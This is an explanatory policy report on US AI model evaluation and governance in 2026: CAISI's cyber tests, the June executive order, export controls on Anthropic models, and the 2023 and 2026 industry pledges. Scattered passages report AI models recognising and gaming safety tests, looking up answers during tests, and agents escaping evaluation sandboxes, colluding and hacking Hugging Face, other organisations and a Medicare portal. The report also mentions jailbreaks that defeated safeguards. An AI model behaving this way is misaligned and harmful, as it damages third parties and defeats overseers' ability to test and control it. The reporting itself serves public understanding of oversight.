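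Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended heavily on how the evaluators framed it. It refused most of the 30 cyber requests that had a clearly malicious purpose, even when the evaluators used a public jailbreak. It never refused on ten longer tasks that involved building a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) but stated no malicious purpose. A buyer who saw only the first test would think the model had strong safeguards against hacking.

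CAISI also tested the model's capabilities. The model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for building exploits, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for its restricted model, Mythos Preview.

Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench. It failed to reach the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in all 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in an average of 20. By the 3/*n* rule, those 41 failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks.

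The same assessment puts GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's earlier report. The difference is small, but nearly three times the earlier report's margin of error. Small changes in set-up can produce a difference of that size, so a gap of two or three points between models doesn't mean much.

The evaluators also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack in one of ten runs. With so few runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But one success shows that the model can complete the attack, and for a dangerous ability that probably matters more than the exact rate.

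### What the tests miss

#### Narrow coverage

All of ExploitBench's 41 tasks involve flaws in one piece of software, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. When CAISI tailored attacks to GLM-5.2, it used one attacker goal and one route. These choices are reasonable for a laboratory with limited time, but the results are too narrow to support general claims such as "this model is bad at hacking" or "this agent is secure".

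In a list of open research questions, NIST acknowledges that people often describe a test of one thing as a measure of another, for instance by calling accuracy on maths problems "mathematical reasoning". It also warns that evaluators generalise some results without good reason. For now, it asks how to solve these problems more than it tells testers what to do.

Reliability is another gap. An agent that always completes the same 80% of its tasks has the same average score as one that completes every task 80% of the time. The hospital could work around the first agent's failures by not giving it the tasks it fails, but it would have to check everything the second did. Princeton University researchers raised this issue in a *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which gave NIST findings from their own work on agent reliability.

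Two NIST programmes try to broaden what AI testing covers. The AI Technology Evaluation tests models on data they have not seen before, which should stop them from passing by memory, and begins with models that handle both images and text. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported its launch in July. ARIA combines experts' judgments with feedback from human testers to see how systems perform in varied real-world conditions (GovCIO Media & Research, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). The human testers should notice failures that a fixed list of questions would miss.

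#### Models that recognise a test

AI models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested, which would make their scores too good. In June 2026, a laboratory called Neo Research reported that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) cites reasoning from DeepSeek's V4 Pro that described a scenario as probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 could also recognise tests.

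The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a November report that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, and that their behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

CAISI has also published figures on models cheating in tests. In some tests, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. CAISI reviewed the records of such tests and found that models had sometimes looked up the answer online. Across 40 tasks, it identified three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for the other models. These cases are too few to change the rankings much.

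This kind of cheating also has fairly simple remedies, such as blocking the relevant websites or reading the records afterwards. Test recognition is harder to prevent. Secret questions keep a model from having the answers in advance, but it can still detect that an inbox full of invented emails is fake. Evaluators can make the inbox more realistic and check the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognized the test, though the written reasoning may not show this.

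#### A weak link to real harm

The simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route to the target. UK AISI and CAISI list these limits themselves, and conclude only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it a way in. CAISI's biology tests are similarly limited, because they measure whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right. A detailed but wrong answer would count against the model's safeguards even if it helped nobody.

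Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its tendency to refuse. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), deals more directly with harm. It covers how to measure uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI, and is open for comment until February 2027. The usual design gives the same task to two groups, one with the AI system and one without, and compares their results. If novices with a chatbot do no better than novices with a search engine, the chatbot's alarming answers may not matter much. Such studies are slow because they need human volunteers, and for the worst harms the volunteers can only do a harmless substitute for the real task.

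Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentioned reports that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. NIST has since published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, also lists an update to the agency's general guide on cybersecurity incidents as future work.

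## What does the government ask of developers before they release a powerful model?

Federal officials ask developers of the most capable AI models to let the government test those models before release, but no statute requires developers to agree. As of December 2026, the requests come through testing agreements between CAISI and individual companies, and through a partly classified process that Trump set up in the June 2026 order. In both cases officials want to use the model itself. In that respect the requests go further than Biden's 2023 order, which required companies to report the results of their own tests.

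### CAISI and its agreements with five companies

In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute also set up a taskforce so that agencies could test AI for national security risks together. By May 2026, according to CAISI, the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies.

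The centre's mission changed along with its name in June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But the centre kept much of its old work. It still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It now also checks foreign AI systems for hidden malicious behaviour and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. That last task is in tension with testing, because the same small office now examines American companies' models and defends those companies abroad.

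In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements* (2026) reports that they cover pre-release tests and targeted research, and that the two older agreements now reflect Lutnick's directives.

The detailed terms of the agreements are not public, though they largely determine how useful the tests are. An outsider can't tell how many days CAISI gets with a model, whether it sees the final version, or what happens if it finds a serious flaw just before release. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department in August to explain press reports that CAISI had removed documentation about the agreements.

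CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce official who said the appointment was always temporary, but Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced Fall out. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

The White House also seems to have restricted what CAISI may publish. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo. Within weeks, Republican Senator Ted Budd objected. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces a letter in which he argues that published findings help American researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. CAISI did publish its tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so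 the pause was either brief or aimed mostly at American models. But by November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, still had no permanent leader, and had staff reporting to the White House.

### What the AI Action Plan recommended

The testing recommendations in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 are mostly about improving the government's own ability to test AI. The plan recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and that NIST publish guidance to help agencies evaluate the AI they use.

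The plan acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produces a particular output, which makes models hard to rely on in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It called for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme of research on this problem, known as interpretability, as well as on controlling AI systems and making them robust against attack. It also called for academics to compete to find weaknesses in AI systems. The plan did not ask developers to demonstrate any level of robustness before release.

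The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations against the public record as of 27 August 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33. These categories are generous, because most of the evidence is guidance, announcements and requests for information. CAISI's evaluations are among the more solid results, but the Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use them when buying AI or protecting infrastructure. Its account of the year does not mention the interpretability and robustness research.

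### Why Trump signed an order in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to a small group of partners because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell soon called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about it. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order that followed but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (Associated Press report in Newsday, 2026).

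Trump was supposed to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives watching. He cancelled that day, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He had reportedly rejected the draft after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns about it. Trump signed a revised version without a ceremony on 2 June. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30. BGR found only one other notable change: the commerce secretary was added to the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had only delayed the order, since Trump then signed "practically the same document".

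Developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so a 90-day review could hold one model back until its successor was nearly ready. But a short review can be inconclusive. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects responses from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Theo Bearman, a researcher there, points out that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the limited time that companies gave them.

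### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the new process. Its leaders are the treasury secretary, the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects classified networks. They must consult several other officials, including NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI.

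#### Clause (a): classified benchmarks

The White House order requires these officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials. They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its own model scored.

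The 2023 order used a computing threshold, which a company could check in advance. Trump's threshold is based directly on the dangerous ability, which is better in principle, but the number is secret. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may not know beforehand whether a model qualifies. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but told the Associated Press that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is fighting, such as Anthropic.

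The benchmarks also cover only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would fall outside them. Bearman wants officials to add biological, chemical and nuclear risks, along with the ability to automate AI research. O'Brien wants the NSA to include internal models whatever the developer's release plans, because companies use their strongest models internally first, sometimes for a long time, and may never release them.

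#### Clause (b): up to 30 days of access

Clause (b) directs officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The framework would also let them give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. Developers could help choose those partners, who would get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

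The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October. The government could have it from 1 September, and the public might get it in November or not at all. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still be within the order's terms.

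The clause does not specify what happens if the government finds something alarming. Bearman asked that the framework set out how companies should act on the findings before passing a model on.

#### Clause (c): no authority for licensing

The last clause, which the White House quotes most, provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts the clause with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

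Clause (c) limits the government less than it seems to. The order could not have created a licensing system without a statute, and Just Security predicts that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The clause stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for licensing, but it does not forbid licensing under other authority. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

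### What happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The directive barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using them, DW reported. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide, presumably because an online service can't easily check each user's citizenship. *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy, puts the suspension ninety minutes after the directive and alleges that officials had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

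The Wilson Center attributes the decision to reports from Anthropic's partners about jailbreaks that defeated the models' safeguards. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick explained the reversal by saying that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a preview for only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It had planned to give everyone access, but said in its launch announcement that it had limited the release at the government's request. Quartz (2026) traces the request to two White House offices, one for cybersecurity policy and the other for science and technology policy, and cites a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving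 access customer by customer. OpenAI complied reluctantly, and *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes its view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model broadly the next day.

CAISI, which has the government's most experienced public testing staff, played only a minor part in both decisions, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer attributes the Anthropic decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president.

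### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The framework that clause (b) calls for did not yet exist when officials intervened in these two releases. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that they had finished it by the deadline but would not describe its contents. The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft.

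Most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed at the White House the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one (its developer keeps the weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, a covered model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit near-final models, which is sensible because an early version can behave quite differently from the product.

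The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on security grounds. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a check before release matters more for open models. The exclusion does have practical reasons. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, and their developers are unlikely to hand unreleased work to the NSA. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's best model was also about eight months behind the American frontier, so officials could argue that they will already have seen the same abilities in a closed model.

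Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the 4 August meeting. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also lists Google as a participant. Two days after the meeting, Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present had agreed to the arrangement. The White House has not published a list of participants.

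No model is publicly known to have gone through the finished framework. Forlini names two models, GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, that the government saw under looser arrangements before their general release in July.

### Can a developer refuse?

On paper, developers can refuse without consequence, because the order sets no penalty and doesn't require them to submit a model or fix what the testers find. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, complained that the country can't regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

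Other critics think the rules are voluntary only in name. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI's acceptance of a limited launch two weeks later shows the threat worked. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's essay *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Its author had argued when Trump signed the order that it amounted to involuntary licensing, and saw both interventions as confirmation.

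The Center for American Progress goes beyond the evidence when it writes of companies being punished for not complying. Public accounts of the Fable episode describe a security problem, and Anthropic had welcomed the order. Both cases also came before the framework existed, so they are evidence of the government's general power over developers but provide little evidence of how officials will run the review.

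The government does have that power, though. Besides export controls, the administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over a Pentagon contract. A company could sue over a restriction it thought unlawful, but a lawsuit takes months, and a new model may be out of date by then. Two of the leading developers were also reportedly preparing public share sales that summer, a bad time to have a flagship product suspended. Ropes & Gray adds that if most large developers take part, customers and courts may come to treat review as part of ordinary care, and a company that stays out would look careless.

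The government can probably stop a release when it wants to, at least for a few weeks, but it has made no commitment about when it will. Officials don't have to act if a model does badly in the tests, and they could still intervene if it does well.

### The argument over publication

Some of the secrecy is justified. Developers can train their models to resist published attacks, and a detailed account of what a model can break into would help criminals. Companies also need to protect trade secrets in unreleased models.

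None of these reasons obviously applies to the procedure, meaning who takes part, how officials choose trusted partners, and what happens after a bad result. On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. In the letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies accept that officials may need to withhold some portions. But they argue that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and leaves Congress to write AI law without seeing the rules already in use.

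As a compromise, Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep the red-teaming benchmarks classified and publish a simpler test, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. A test based on computing power would have the same weakness as Biden's threshold. That would matter less in a first screen, which has to catch every model worth examining but can catch a few extra ones without much harm.

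On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the participants' names and the terms of participation. It sued four agencies on 1 September, when they had produced nothing. It is not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Among other arguments, it cites the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July. OpenAI and two independent evaluators published detailed accounts of that incident within about six weeks, but outside researchers can't find out whether the government's review tests for the same failure.

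Allied governments also don't know how much access they will get. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that the UK AI Security Institute would not get access to the two companies' newest models, although the institute had published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by December. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the White House had not released the framework, and it was still unclear whether the framework limits sharing with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.

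More changes may follow. In early October, a new White House task force on AI's risks and opportunities began work under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its report is due in early 2027.

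## What have AI companies promised the White House, and have they kept the promises?

AI companies have twice promised the White House that they would check their own models for dangers. In the 2023 commitments, 16 companies promised to red-team new models before release and to publish reports on what the models could and could not do. In the September 2026 accord, six companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards.

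*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found public evidence that the average company had done about half of what it promised in the first pledge. The second pledge is too new to judge because its first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026. Under both pledges, the companies do the checking themselves or hire someone to do it, unlike under the framework of the June 2026 order.

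### The 2023 commitments

Seven companies made the first commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching its own AI product.

Each company made eight commitments, on subjects ranging from computer security to cancer research. Two of them matter most here, one on testing and one on public reports.

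The testing commitment covers internal and external tests before release. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), independent experts would do part of the work. The companies promised to give "significant attention" to five kinds of risk:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws
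- the effects of connecting a model to other systems, including physical ones
- the model's ability to copy itself
- harms to society, such as bias and discrimination

Three months later, Biden reused nearly the same list, without the last item, in section 4.2 of the 2023 order.

In the reporting commitment, companies promised to tell the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The reports would also cover safety evaluations and the attacks testers tried before the company decided to release the model.

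The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore have released its best model yet without testing it and still kept its promise. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. No federal regulation has replaced them, so by their own terms the commitments still stand. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not cancel them, because the companies had made them separately.

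### How the companies scored

The White House created no system for checking whether companies kept their promises, so Wang and colleagues built one. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge. They then searched for documents that each company had published by 31 December 2024, and gave the company a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so a company could raise its score by publishing more.

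Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team blames vague wording for much of the disagreement, so a company could sincerely believe it had kept a promise that others think it broke.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only about five months before the cutoff.

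The average is slightly inflated because companies that made no sound or image models automatically got the points for four indicators. Those indicators concern labels and watermarks for AI-generated sound and images. Without them, the average would be about 47%.

The results on testing and reporting were uneven:

| Promise | Companies with adequate public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 |
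| External red-teaming | 8 |
| Red-teaming for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Public report on capabilities | 16 |
| Public report on safety evaluations | 5 |

The companies averaged 35% on the three red-teaming indicators. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned all three points. Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce earned none. Amazon and Microsoft had documented internal red-teaming but not external red-teaming, which an outsider would find more convincing.

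Every company described what its models could do, which is also good advertising. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published safety evaluations.

#### What public evidence cannot show

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public documentation. A company with a zero for red-teaming may have tested its models thoroughly and not published the results. That would not have broken the pledge, because only the reporting commitment required companies to publish anything. Most companies also scored zero on protecting their model weights, where secrecy can be sensible because a detailed account of the protections would help a thief.

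If the companies' documents are accurate, the red-teaming scores are therefore best read as a minimum estimate of compliance. The public reporting scores measure compliance more directly, because a report that researchers can't find after a long search has done little to inform the public.

Points can also overstate what a company did, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Similarly, a point for external red-teaming doesn't show how long the testers had, how hard they tried or whether the company fixed what they found.

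The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff, so the two-month head start probably doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, high scores mostly went to companies that would have done much of this work anyway.

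The companies' own accounts don't reliably show whether they kept their promises. Meta said it had met its commitment to share safety information with governments and other companies, but it cited material it had released to everyone. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress, and six replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the answers as showing evidence of work on red-teaming and watermarks, but less on information sharing and public reporting.

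The study recommends that future pledges use precise wording, set duties that fit each company's role, and allow the public to verify what companies have done. Thirteen months after the study appeared, the White House announced a new pledge.

### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which some accounts call the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it.

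Zuckerberg and Huang signed for their companies. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

Microsoft and Amazon are the most notable companies that did not sign the accord. Both were among the first seven companies to make the 2023 commitments, and Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) notes that Microsoft develops its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Only five of the 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments signed the accord. The sixth signatory, xAI, was not one of the 16.

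The text has fewer than 400 words. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend) during training and deployment. The risks it watches for include hacking and biological and chemical threats.
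2. **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors. It also has to ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

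Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. Finance staff keep the books, internal auditors check their work, an outside firm checks the books again, and a board committee hears from all three. The main difference is that securities law sets rules for who may audit a listed company and investors can read the auditor's opinion, while the accord has no equivalent of either.

#### Models that hacked other people's systems

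In the first layer, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This clause follows a series of incidents companies disclosed in the summer of 2026.

Developers often test a model's hacking skills in an evaluation environment, a group of computers that should have no route to the outside world. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from one and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and working together beforehand. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also reported that a model had reached beyond its test environment, and according to New Vision, Google has admitted such hacks too.

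In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The 2023 commitments were a poor fit for this problem. They mostly addressed what a model might do after release, often when used by someone with bad intentions. In these cases, the developers still controlled the models, and nobody had asked the models to attack real companies. A promise to test a model before release can't prevent harm the model does during the test. The accord's controls start earlier, during training.

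The board committee may also be a response to a real weakness. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. If that account is right, a direct line from safety staff to independent directors could have made the warnings harder to ignore.

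The word "unintended" is there because developers need to run hacking tests on their own practice systems. But usually only the developer knows what it intended, and the accord's four layers don't include telling the victim. In October the White House's new AI task force asked for more, telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

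#### The dates agreed on 3 December

The accord set no deadlines. The task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026, and the White House then published the dates they had agreed on. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates by company duty.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
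- announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls

Each company has committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company will also "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance, which makes the meeting a goal rather than a commitment.

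The order of these steps is a little odd, because the auditor may start work a month before the company has settled the standards that its controls must meet. If the board committee meets in January, it could review compliance with standards that are only days old. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. Because the standards are internal, six companies could each adopt a different minimum.

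Still, the accord is easier to check than the 2023 commitments were, because it sets dates. Anyone will be able to see by early January whether the six companies have announced their roadmaps. It may be harder to tell whether a company has hired an auditor or formed a team, because it could do either without announcing it.

### The two pledges compared

| | 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
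|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies | 6 companies |
| What gets tested | New models, for a list of risks | The company's controls over its models |
| When | Before release | During training and deployment |
| By whom | Company staff and independent experts | An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator |
| What the public learns | Capabilities, limits, proper uses and safety tests | Nothing that the four layers require |
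| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

The biggest change is that the accord has an auditor assess whether the company's controls work, whereas the 2023 commitments have independent experts attack the model. One auditor might red-team the model and try to get it out of its test environment, while another might read the company's procedures, interview staff and confirm that they ran the tests they were supposed to. The second approach would catch a company that skipped its own tests, but it would miss a flaw that those tests weren't designed to find.

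The accord allows either approach, but the White House's December statement describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which suggests something closer to the first.

The public learns less under the accord because its reports go to directors, whereas in 2023 the companies promised public reports. The five companies that signed both pledges are still committed to publishing if they consider the 2023 pledge still in force. xAI never promised the White House that it would publish such reports.

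By the standards that Wang and colleagues proposed, the accord is better targeted than its 2023 predecessor, because most of its signatories build frontier models, though Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. Its wording is hardly more precise, since "robust internal controls" is as open to interpretation as anything in the 2023 text. The accord is weaker than the 2023 text on public verification.

### The argument over self-regulation

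The accord requires an independent auditor but does not define the term. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the audit leaves out the main risks. Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their business ties to the developer, and state in their reports what they did not examine.

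Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from such rules, but the point about conflicts of interest is sound. The developer chooses and pays the auditor and can choose a different one next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Musk, who signed the accord, joked that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

Other critics focus on enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish companies that broke it. Barbry added that an audit, the strongest tool in the document, won't by itself stop a model from escaping. The accord sets no penalty, though a company that breaks a public promise may face legal action under other laws.

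Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society thinks voluntary steps don't change the underlying incentives. In the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) cite his view that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the American public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. The reporters also note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before.

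The case for self-regulation is largely that it is fast and flexible. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step, although it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, and that innovation includes better ways of making models safe.

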